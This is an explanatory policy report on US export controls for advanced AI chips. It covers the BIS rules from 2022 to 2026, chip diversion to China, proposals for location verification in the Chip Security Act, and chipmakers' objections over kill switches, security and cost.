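# AI Chip Export Controls and the Demand for Location Verification and Hardware-Enabled Governance

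## US controls on AI chips and the limits of their enforcement

An AI chip is a processor built for training and running large AI models. Nvidia's H100, H200 and Blackwell chips are the best-known examples, and AMD sells competing products such as the MI325X. Training a leading model takes many thousands of these chips working together in data centres, so a country that cannot buy them in quantity will find it harder to build such models. Since October 2022 the United States has used that dependence by requiring companies to get a government licence before sending the more powerful chips to China. Over the following four years it extended the requirement to other countries, to Chinese-owned firms wherever they operate and, most recently, to some data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers.

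The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the US controls on AI chips. It justified the first controls in a press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), which said that China uses advanced chips and supercomputers to produce weapons, to speed up military planning and decisions, and to monitor its own citizens. A year later, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS was more explicit about AI, writing that models trained on such chips can improve the design and use of advanced weapons and surveillance tools.

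AI chips are hard to control because the same H100 can train a model that reads medical scans or one that identifies military targets, and the chip looks identical in either case. BIS therefore bases its rules on destinations, buyers and uses, all of which can change after the chip leaves the factory.

### The rules from 2022 to 2026

BIS announced the first controls on 7 October 2022, and the part covering chips took effect two weeks later. BIS added high-performance chips, and computers containing them, to the Commerce Control List, which lists goods that need a licence for certain destinations. It also extended its jurisdiction to certain chips made in foreign factories. Without this extension, the rule would have missed many of the chips it was meant to control, because Nvidia designs its chips in the United States but relies largely on Taiwanese factories to make them.

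By October 2023 BIS was worried about diversion, the movement of legally exported chips to countries or users not allowed to have them. Its second rule, in force from 17 November 2023, extended the licence requirement beyond China to many countries that raise national-security or missile-proliferation concerns or are under a US arms embargo, except for a group of allies and partners. BIS presumed it would approve licences for buyers in most of the added countries, but refuse them for any firm with its headquarters or ultimate parent company in China or another embargoed country. Such a firm now needed a licence anywhere in the world. The bureau explained that Chinese companies could otherwise set up data centres abroad and keep training their models there.

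The most ambitious rule was barely applied. In January 2025, at the very end of the Biden administration, BIS published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, or AI Diffusion Rule. It set up a tiered worldwide licensing system, with exceptions for trusted destinations, and added a control on the weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) of certain closed AI models. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. That same month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and issued warnings instead. According to the firm's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, BIS told foreign companies that training models for Chinese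 military or intelligence purposes could put them on the Entity List, its register of restricted parties, even if they had broken no export rule.

Policy towards China itself then loosened. Until January 2026 BIS had reviewed applications to send advanced AI chips to China under a presumption of denial, so that refusal was the default. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for the H200 and comparable or weaker chips. The ceiling is a "total processing performance" below 21,000 (roughly, trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved) and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. An exporter must certify, among other things, that:

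- its shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States;
- the sales will not delay any American order;
- the Chinese customer will screen the people who use the chips remotely;
- an independent US laboratory will test a sample from every shipment before it leaves.

These conditions apply mostly before export. After that, compliance depends largely on the customer keeping its commitments, although BIS reserves the right to check the certifications by any method it considers appropriate. Oddly, under the rule, a company in China may now have its application for H200s judged on the merits, while its subsidiary in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial.

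BIS's next clarification concerned that subsidiary and addressed confusion BIS itself had caused. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese-owned firms abroad into its new worldwide licence system. When BIS stopped enforcing that system, exporters began to ask whether the older requirement had lapsed too. BIS replied on 31 May 2026, in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), that a licence had been required since 17 November 2023 and still was. The guidance does not require bona fide data-centre operators to stop using chips they already have. Quartz (2026) reported that the question was whether Chinese AI companies with operations in countries like Malaysia had been able to acquire high-end processors in the meantime.

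The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, restores the earlier country-based licences and adds five countries: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. American-owned buyers there are exempt, subject to reporting. The official reason for adding the five countries, quoted in the Associated Press story *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (ABC News, 2026), is that they "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The rule also covers chips bound for data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese-owned firms. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the drafting to the Treasury and the National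 Security Council, so BIS does not always draft the rules it enforces.

### From the chip designer to the data centre

These rules depend on knowing where the chips go, and the sales chain makes that difficult. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes how Nvidia's chips reach end customers. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia. Others buy complete servers containing the chips from firms such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte or HPE. Others buy through distributors, of which only a few are large (TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics). Distributors seldom deal with the final customer and instead sell through a great many small resellers all over the world.

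The law places the heaviest duties on companies early in the chip supply chain, now including manufacturers. Under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), companies that fabricate and package advanced chips must look into the firms that order them, and fabricators must report to BIS every quarter on some of these customers.

Beyond the first sale, a seller's liability depends on what it knew. Suppose Nvidia sells chips to a server builder, the builder sells servers to a distributor, and a reseller passes them to a buyer with an address in Kuala Lumpur, who ships them on to Shenzhen. Nvidia and the builder are not responsible for that last step unless they knew that the reseller meant to divert the goods. Under the regulations, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability. BIS's guidance lists "red flags", such as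 an order that does not fit the buyer's stated needs, and a seller who sees one must inquire. A seller also may not "self-blind", for example by telling its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing what the chips are for. But a seller who asks reasonable questions and gets plausible answers from a distributor two steps removed from the final buyer has usually done what the law requires.

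The reseller and the buyer remain liable wherever they are, because US export law still applies to the goods abroad, but enforcing it against them can be difficult. As Avellar and Grunewald point out, BIS can impose civil penalties on a foreign company by itself, but a criminal case needs a Justice Department indictment and then an extradition. Even establishing the facts may require company records and site visits that a foreign government has to permit. Under its 2022 policy for such cases, BIS would put a company on a list of unverified parties if the host government had not allowed a check within 60 days, and start moving it to the Entity List after another 60. The equipment could be moved by truck during those four months.

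BIS holds licence applications and export filings that record quantities and named end users, but these cover shipments over time and do not show which chips are in a given building today. BIS requires only the data-centre operators it has approved in advance, called "validated end users", to keep an inventory and report on it twice a year. Serial numbers on labels are weak evidence because labels can be copied. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with Super Micro helped stage dummy servers with copied labels for inspectors after the real machines had gone to China.

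BIS has limited means to make up for this. The administration has asked Congress for $450 million for the bureau in the 2027 fiscal year, but Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even this would give it the staff and technology its task requires. Nobody knows how many chips have been diverted, though researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) regard it as indisputable that some have. In CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen attribute part of the difficulty to resale. No one is currently responsible for knowing where each chip is meant to be, however many times it changes hands, and they propose giving that duty to a single body, which could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party.

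### Where the chip is, who has it and what it is for

An enforcer has to establish three things about an exported chip, which Avellar and Grunewald call its end-location, end-user and end-use. The rules have come to depend on all three. The 2022 controls depended mainly on destination, although they already restricted supercomputer projects in China. The 2023 rule made the owner's nationality decisive even where the location was acceptable, and the rule of November 2026 covers chips that are in a permitted country and belong to a permitted company but are used for somebody else. A check that settles one of these points may not settle the others. For example, an enforcer could confirm that a server is in Johor without learning that its owner's parent company is in Beijing.

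Location verification is any method that lets someone other than the owner check where a chip is. The traditional method is to send an inspector, while newer proposals rely on attestation, a cryptographic proof of a chip's identity and sometimes of the software it runs. The chip produces this proof with a secret key stored inside it. Attestation alone does not show where the chip is, but a server at a known place can time the chip's reply to calculate the maximum distance between them. This works only when the chip is switched on and connected, so it cannot locate chips while they are in a warehouse or on a ship.

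Know-your-customer (KYC) checks address the question of who has the chip. The term comes from banking and refers to the duty of a seller or cloud provider to establish who its customer is and who owns that customer. KYC works best before the sale, when a search of company registers may expose a shell company or a Chinese parent, but it does little to detect a transfer six months later.

How chips are used is the hardest thing to establish. A seller can compare a customer's stated use with its line of business, though Avellar and Grunewald themselves rate this check as low in effectiveness. An auditor can review a cloud provider's records of how much computing power each client received. More detailed information would have to come from the hardware, so researchers have proposed hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions built into a chip, its firmware or its server that help verify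 or enforce a rule. Timed location checks are a modest example. Other mechanisms would record how much computing a customer has done, or stop a chip from working without a valid licence. Hardware-enabled governance means using such functions to implement rules on AI, including export controls.

There are four competing views on how to address the gap between the rules and their enforcement. Supporters of the Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, want to require exported AI chips to have some means of verifying their location. Opponents of a mandate would let chipmakers and their customers decide whether to adopt such tools. Others would rather fund more inspectors, better customer checks and independent auditors accredited by BIS than rely on the chips themselves. The most far-reaching proposals would go beyond location verification and build rules into the hardware about who may use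 a chip, how much computing they may do with it and for what purpose.

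## The case for requiring exported chips to prove where they are

Supporters of the Chip Security Act argue that BIS licenses chip exports it cannot track. If the bureau lets a server go to Malaysia, officials have no routine way to learn whether it is still there a month later. When the proposal first reached Congress, TechSpot reported that BIS had no information about where exported chips were. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, similarly wrote that "we have no idea where they go". Both claims are slightly overstated, because BIS does hold filings and inventories, but the complaint is fair for most chips abroad.

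### What supporters expect from location checks

More inspectors would be of limited help. An investigator who suspects smuggling has to follow a trail through several countries and many companies, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes this as almost impossible with the resources BIS has. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy are also concerned about staffing. An automated check needs far less labour, because a trusted server could query thousands of machines in a day and officials would have to look only at those that did not return a valid response.

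Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, told Reuters before the bill's introduction that the technology for tracking chips was readily available and that much of it was already in Nvidia's products. Foster is a former particle physicist who has designed several computer chips. Independent experts whom Reuters interviewed agreed with him. They had in mind delay-based location verification, which Tim Fist, a former engineer, expected to show what country a chip was in, but not its street address.

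The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him otherwise in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) relays his account of their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this." The account rests on Foster's recollection, since Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about it. It is plausible because Nvidia announced a monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 and confirmed that its data could indicate which country a chip is in. But reporting the location of a cooperative customer's chips is easier than catching a customer who is hiding them, and Nvidia would not say whether the technology could prevent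 smuggling.

Supporters also present verification as a way to sell more chips. They argue that Washington refuses or delays some sales because it fears losing track of the goods, so a chip that can show where it is should be easier to license. The preamble of the original bill expressed the hope that better detection would allow more partner countries to receive "streamlined and larger shipments". This would matter in markets such as Malaysia and Thailand, which came under the licence requirement in November 2026. But no version of the bill loosens any control, so exporters would take on the new duties immediately, with only the possibility of easier licensing later. A draft from July 2025 suggested faster licensing for chips with improved security features, but the amendment of June 2026 leaves that out and only requires the Commerce Department to include any recommendations for more flexibility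 in its reports to Congress.

For many members of Congress, the military stakes matter more than the commercial ones. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the United States needs confidence that exported chips "don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, came to the Chip Security Act through an investigation of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer. Asianet Newsable reports that his committee presented the bill as a response to the concerns in its DeepSeek report, which covered the company's use of Nvidia chips.

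Moolenaar and Bill Huizenga, the Michigan Republican who leads the House bill, both say it carries out the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan recommends that the Commerce Department and two White House offices work with industry to explore using new and existing location verification features on advanced AI chips to keep the chips out of countries of concern. That supports the sponsors' aim and their belief that some of the features already exist. It does not commit the administration to a mandate, since officials could explore the idea with Nvidia for years without requiring anything.

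Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*, quoting NBC News, describes a letter supporting the bill from six companies that specialise in tracking international shipments of sensitive technology. They argued that the bill would make American chip companies more competitive and close loopholes in the export controls. They would also profit from it, because a legal duty to account for every exported AI chip would create a large new market for tracking firms. They do this work for a living and may well be right about what is feasible, but their assurances deserve as much scepticism as those of chipmakers who would bear the cost.

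### From a tracking mandate to a choice of methods

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced the bill on 8 May 2025 (LegiPlex, *Us Congress Senate Bill SB1705*, 2025). A week later, Huizenga, Foster and colleagues introduced the House version, *Chip Security Act* (2025), with four sponsors from each party. Its text has changed considerably since. The table compares the original House bill (archived in AGORA, *Chip Security Act 2025*, 2025) with a replacement text circulated that summer (U.S. House, *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act*, 2025) and the version Huizenga offered for the annual defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

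| | May 2025 bill | July 2025 draft | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the mechanism must verify | The chip's location | The chip's location | Whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern" |
| Accepted methods | No list; any software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanism that verifies location | On-site audits or inventories; certification by a US-headquartered company that controls the chips; ping-based checks; other methods Commerce accepts | The same four, with certification also open to other companies Commerce considers reliable |
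| Deadline | 180 days after enactment | One year | One year, with a report to Congress at 210 days and a proposed rule at 270 |
| Who reports diversion | Licence holders, promptly, if they obtain credible information | Licence holders, on the same terms | No automatic duty; Commerce may require a report when a check fails |
| Kill switches | No exclusion | Commerce has no instruction to require them | Commerce has no instruction to require them |

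Within six months, the May 2025 bill would have required every covered chip to have location verification before export. Commerce would also have had a year to study other mechanisms, including "workload verification" (checking what kind of computation a chip is running) and ways to alter how a chip works after someone has acquired it illicitly. If Commerce found any of these appropriate, it would have had to require them within another two years. Foster's initial plan went further. He told Reuters that he wanted rules to stop unlicensed chips from booting up, but the bill he sponsored left that idea for Commerce to study.

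By July the drafters had removed workload verification and the altering of smuggled chips from the study. They added a clause stating that nothing in the act directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A kill switch would let someone disable a chip remotely, and geofencing would stop it working outside an approved area. A similar clause covered hardware-based location mechanisms, leaving software and firmware as options. Read literally, these clauses mean only that the act does not order Commerce to impose such features. They do not stop Commerce from using any other powers it has to require them, so the wording gives companies no guarantee against kill switches.

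The July draft also introduced the list of accepted methods, which changed the bill more than the extra six months did. Under the May text, a chipmaker would probably have had to add a location feature to its products. Under the July text, an exporter could comply without changing the chip, either by having auditors visit the data centre or by having an American cloud company certify that it could account for all its chips. The cloud company would need continuous and secure control over the chips to certify this. Supporters can defend this approach as sensible because a chip in a Microsoft data centre in Johor poses less risk than one sold through three resellers to an unknown company.

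In August 2025 the same approach appeared in a discussion draft for that year's defence bill. Huizenga (2025), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, kept the one-year deadline, the four methods, the reporting duty and the clause on kill switches. The text still contains the drafters' queries, including one about the register of exported chips that BIS would be allowed to keep: "What is the record that is required to be maintained?" Congress did not enact the proposal that year.

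On 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors announced the Super Micro indictment, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a substitute text of the Chip Security Act. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* reported a vote of 42 to 0, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote. The substitute kept the one-year deadline and the choice of methods but replaced the location requirement with a narrower test. An exported chip would need a mechanism that "enables reliable verification" of whether someone had illegally diverted it to a destination of concern, "to the maximum extent practicable".

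The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), says the accepted mechanisms could include on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers. The office expected BIS to need about ten more employees, at a total cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. Companies without licences that make, sell or transfer advanced chips would have to give Commerce information on request. The office also expected the bill to expose very few additional people and firms to penalties, though a budget forecast is weak evidence about deterrence.

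The amendment of June 2026 kept the test of illegal diversion but required an assessment first. On the day of enactment, Commerce would begin studying possible mechanisms, their costs and possible incentives for industry to adopt them. It would then recommend mechanisms that work, are technically feasible and cost-effective, and preserve American technological leadership. The requirement on exporters would apply only "to the extent consistent with the recommendations". This limit replaced the March standard of what was practicable, and it meant that if Commerce disliked the mandate, it could recommend very little and still obey the law.

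The original bill obliged licence holders to tell BIS if they had credible information that a chip was in the wrong place or with the wrong user, or that someone had tampered with it. A company that never looked would seldom have such information. The June amendment would let Commerce require a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of forbidden destinations, after a reasonable time for repairs. This trigger is better because a chip's failure to respond would itself start an inquiry, but the reporting requirement is weaker because Commerce could choose not to impose it.

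What the mechanism must show has also changed. A "destination of concern" is a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or another country that Commerce designates. Suppose a reseller moves a server from its licensed address in Kuala Lumpur to a Chinese-owned firm in Johor. Under the May 2025 bill, a licence holder who learned of this would have to report it, since both the location and the user differ from those in the application. A mechanism that met the June 2026 test might not flag the move, because the server is still in Malaysia. The amendment allows Commerce to verify who owns a chip and to keep a record of its current end user, but does not require it to do either.

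Commerce also gained ways to adjust the mandate. It could vary the required mechanism by region and by company, which would allow light checks on established American operators and stricter ones on unfamiliar buyers. It could waive any requirement if, among other conditions, it found that the mechanisms unduly burdened American competitiveness, provided it sent Congress a quantitative justification 30 days beforehand. Commerce could also choose whether to require later enhancements to the mechanisms, whereas the 2025 bill had obliged it to require any it judged appropriate.

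Some of the bill's supporters still describe something closer to the first version. The day before the March vote, the advocacy group FDD Action said in its *Action Alert* (2026) that the bill would require chip manufacturers to implement technical security measures. The House Select Committee on China's summary of the 2025 bill listed location verification and mandatory reporting by chipmakers. The June text would permit Commerce to impose both, but Commerce could also meet its obligations with audits and certificates, without a reporting rule.

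### The 2026 defence bill

The sponsors are trying to pass the bill as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. A measure inside the NDAA does not need its own floor vote, and opponents have to persuade the negotiators to remove it. The House had passed its version by mid-October, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). In the Senate, Armed Services Committee Chairman Roger Wicker agreed to put Cotton's bill into a large package of amendments. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported in September that the package was stuck until after the November elections and that industry groups were urging congressional leaders to keep Cotton's bill out.

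Two other export-control bills are grouped with it. The AI OVERWATCH Act, sponsored by Senator Jim Banks, would write the administration's ban on sending the most advanced AI chips to China and other countries of concern into law for 18 months, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would restrict the sale of essential chipmaking equipment to those countries, including equipment from allied suppliers such as the Dutch company ASML. China's government has objected to all three bills. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, called the July move to put them into the defence bill a new escalation in the US-China technology rivalry.

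*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three bills and that the final approval needed was from Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls. Scott supported the measures for the first time on 3 December 2026, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quotes Politico. He did so shortly before a hearing at which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

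In the first week of December the final text had still not appeared, and accounts of it differed on important points. In September, Roll Call had reported that Cotton's bill would require location tracking on the chips themselves and require exporters to report diversion or tampering. According to Faisal's summary of the December package, Commerce would require "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which sounds more like the House's choice of methods. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three bills, said that every exported chip "should be tagged" to show which country it goes to, which an inventory would not do. The points to look for in the final law are therefore whether exporters must report a failed check and whether audits alone can satisfy the requirement.

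### Inspections by appointment and a year to wait

In the LessWrong forum post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the audits the bill accepts need only be "periodic". An owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can move incriminating equipment out beforehand or bring missing equipment back. Rehman, who wants the bill to work but disclaims any legal experience, argues that inspections have to be random or at very short notice, as in nuclear verification.

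The objection is right about the wording. "Periodic" permits surprise visits without requiring them, so whether visits are unannounced depends partly on the rule Commerce writes. Commerce also cannot promise surprise in a country whose government must first approve the visit. The dummy servers in the Super Micro indictment, if the allegations are true, show how smugglers can use advance notice. Less notice would have made the staging harder, but an inspector who reads only the labels can still miss the substitution. To detect it reliably, the inspector would need to check the chips' identity electronically.

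Certification by the operator has the same weakness with less outside scrutiny, because the company vouches for chips it controls. The June 2026 text partly addresses this by requiring secure control over the chips' repair and disposal as well as their operation. A ping-based check needs no appointment, because the server can send its message at any hour. The criticism therefore applies most to a rule that accepts audits or certificates alone, and less to one that combines them with timed checks, as the bill allows.

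Audits would also run into the shortage of inspectors that made location verification attractive. The Congressional Budget Office based its estimate of ten employees on writing rules, processing licences, identifying unlicensed exporters and preparing reports, and did not mention visiting data centres. Unless exporters or their customers pay for the inspections, Commerce could have almost no staff to carry out the verification it is required to do.

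Rehman also objects to the timeline, which depends on which version Congress adopts. If the president signed the defence bill in late December 2026, the original deadline would fall in June 2027. Under the June 2026 amendment, Commerce would report to Congress in July 2027, propose a rule in September and finish it by December. An assessment of better mechanisms would follow by the end of 2028, and exporters might not have to adopt them until the end of 2030. Nvidia will have replaced its current chips long before then. Rehman suspects that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines, but presents this as an assumption.

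A year is not long for a new technical rule that has to go through public comment. These dates are upper limits, so Commerce could finish earlier, as Rehman urges. The bill's requirement that the first mechanisms use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment may matter more than the deadlines. Commerce can require timed checks from the start if it accepts Foster's account of what Nvidia's chips can already do, or settle for audits and leave the chips as they are if it accepts the industry association's account.

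Whichever it chooses, the requirement would apply when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. It would not cover chips that are already abroad and stay where they are, and smugglers who move those chips will not install the mechanism first.

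## The case against a mandate, and what chipmakers did

The companies that would have to carry out the Chip Security Act are its main opponents in Washington. The fullest version of their security argument is Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a statement its chief security officer, David Reber, published in early August 2025. Reber objected to kill switches and to backdoors, which are hidden ways into a system that bypass its normal protections.

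### Security, cost and feasibility

A kill switch built for the US government would also work for anyone who stole the means to use it, which is why Nvidia calls such features "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". If every chip contained the same mechanism, one successful attack could shut down many of them. Nvidia points out that its graphics processing units (GPUs), the processors it sells for AI, also run in MRI scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars. A flaw in the silicon may remain until the owner replaces the chip, whereas a software flaw can be fixed with an update.

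Reber's historical example is the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US National Security Agency initiative. The chip offered strong encryption but let the government read messages through a system that held copies of the keys. Researchers found serious flaws in the design, and according to Nvidia, the mere existence of government access made users less confident in the chip.

This is a good argument against kill switches but a much weaker one against location checks. Clipper gave officials access to what people wrote. A location check uses a server to time a chip's signed reply, which reveals which chip answered and its maximum distance from the server. The server cannot read the owner's data or turn the chip off. The MRI scanners are also largely irrelevant. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), notes that the draft bill excludes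 consumer hardware and edge devices, which process data on the spot instead of in a data centre. The analysis adds that the commerce secretary would, in theory, have to ensure that the required mechanisms created no exploitable weaknesses.

Reber's statement also accepts optional software that the user controls, such as a smartphone's "find my phone" feature. So in August 2025 Nvidia was rejecting controls that someone else imposes on the owner, especially in hardware. It had some reason to fear that a location rule would lead to such controls. The first version of the bill told Commerce to study ways of altering smuggled chips, and its co-sponsor Bill Foster wants to go further. He plans a bill for 2027 that would require an advanced GPU to have a valid licence before it could connect, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking*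 (2026), which summarises an interview in MIT Technology Review.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, AMD and Intel, has focused on cost and feasibility. In July 2025 it wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee with TechNet, a technology lobby group, and other industry bodies. Transformer reported that they called the tracking requirements "burdensome", asked for a full review of feasibility and standards before Congress legislated, and warned that the measures could "come at too great a cost and without achieving its stated goals". AMD and Intel appear to have left the public argument to the association.

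The time and money needed depend on what the rule requires. A major change to a chip's design typically takes two to three years, so the bill's original 180-day deadline would have been unrealistic for a new hardware feature. Updating the firmware on existing chips is a smaller job. According to Transformer, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy estimates that this could take as little as six months and cost less than $1 million. It would also require 100 to 500 landmark servers, the trusted machines that send the timed messages, at about $25,000 a year each. The total of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year is very little for an industry of this size, but it doesn't include the cost of staff to investigate chips that fail to respond.

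The association was still calling the technology untested in March 2026. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies to such complaints that prototypes already work on Nvidia's H100 chips and that Nvidia has called software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". It also accuses the trade associations of wanting the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" before Congress requires it, while opposing the deployment that would validate it.

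The associations still have a point about scale. A demonstration on a few chips shows that the timing works, but not how often an honest owner's chip would fail the check because of a network fault or a repair. If one chip in a thousand failed the check this way each day, a fleet of 100,000 would produce 100 false alarms daily, and somebody would have to distinguish them from smuggling. A trial with a few large operators could measure the false alarm rate before any rule applied everywhere.

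### Beijing and the H20

Nvidia was under pressure from two governments when it published its August statement. In July, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan had recommended that officials explore location verification. At the end of that month, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia's representatives to discuss US efforts at location tracking and other alleged risks in the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025). The H20 is a less powerful chip Nvidia made for Chinese data centres to comply with US export limits. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that the regulator demanded documents on what it said was a backdoor that could shut the chip down remotely.

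On 5 August a senior US official confirmed to Bloomberg that Washington was discussing possible software or physical changes to chips. Nvidia therefore had to persuade Beijing that its chips contained no such features and Washington not to require them. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reported the next day that the company was trying to reassure regulators and the public.

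The regulator does not appear to have published technical evidence of a backdoor. Nvidia's denial is also hard for outsiders to check, because so much of what runs on its chips is proprietary. But the Chip Security Act had not passed, so it could not have required any change to the H20. The episode partly supports the opponents' case, since Beijing raised the alarm when location tracking was only a proposal. But dropping the proposal might not restore much trust, because Beijing had accused Nvidia over a chip that was not subject to any tracking law.

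After Reuters revealed in December 2025 that Nvidia had built location software, The Decoder reported renewed distrust in Beijing, although software experts had told Reuters that a company could verify location without compromising its chips' security. Beijing's 2026 objections to the Chip Security Act are poor evidence of what buyers elsewhere think, because China would gain from weaker enforcement whether or not the checks were safe.

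### Whether tracking has cost chipmakers sales

The commercial argument against a mandate is that it could drive away some of those other buyers. The Trump administration wants the world to build its AI systems on American hardware. If foreign governments come to see tracked chips as surveillance tools, some may buy from Huawei instead, and the United States would lose both the sales and its influence over how those governments use the chips. The fear is reasonable, because a ministry building a national AI system may not want an American company to know how much computing power it has and where, even if the tracking exposes nothing else.

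Chipmakers have lost business in China, but a location-verification mandate did not cause the largest early losses. Nvidia's sales in China were $17 billion in the year to January 2025, or 13% of its total, according to its annual report. In April 2025 the Commerce Department introduced licence requirements for the H20 and for AMD's comparable MI308. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025) reported that Nvidia expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion for H20 inventory, purchase commitments and related reserves, and AMD one of about $800 million. Nvidia did not say how much of its charge was due to the licence rule. Senator Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act three weeks later, so it could not have caused either charge.

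Sales after July 2025 are harder to interpret. A Chinese company that cancelled an H20 order that August might have feared a backdoor, taken the regulator's summons as a hint to buy Chinese chips, or expected Washington to change the licence rules again. Transformer reported that China was trying to triple its production of AI chips in the following year and that Cambricon, a Chinese designer, was gaining momentum. Any of these could reduce Nvidia's revenue in China. Even a buyer that cancelled only because it feared a backdoor would have been reacting to an alleged secret feature, and buyers might react differently to a timing check whose workings they could inspect.

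Buyers outside China also need an alternative to switch to. A 2025 article in Transformer described Huawei as far behind its American competitors in quality and scale, and quoted the historian Chris Miller as saying that Nvidia's Blackwell chips were far better than anything China could make domestically. Huawei's capacity will grow, so its current weakness is less reassuring for a rule that might last a decade. For now, a Malaysian company that dislikes tracking would probably have to accept either a worse chip or an American one from another supplier.

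That second possibility gives Nvidia a reason to prefer a mandate to acting alone. If only Nvidia tracked its chips, a wary customer could switch to AMD without giving up American technology. A law covering both companies would leave only foreign competitors as alternatives.

There is a little direct evidence that customers accept monitoring. Nvidia says that its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, covered more than 100,000 GPUs by the end of November 2026, when it was still optional. Those customers got a free maintenance service in return, so their choice is weak evidence of what a reluctant foreign ministry would do. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* cites two sources who told Reuters that Alphabet, Google's parent company, tracks the location of its own AI chips to protect them from theft. That suggests a sophisticated operator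 does not consider location checks dangerous in themselves. However, Alphabet is tracking chips it owns and does not have to trust anyone else with the results.

No one appears to have published an estimate of sales lost to distrust of location checks. Nvidia's decision to make its software compulsory for some foreign customers may produce better evidence, if those customers start to buy elsewhere. Even then, the cause will be difficult to isolate, because new US licence requirements for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries took effect in the same month.

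### Nvidia's optional software

The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in May 2025 that there was "no evidence" of smuggling to China. Around the same time, Reuters reported that Nvidia said it could not track its chips after selling them. By December, the company had built software that could track them.

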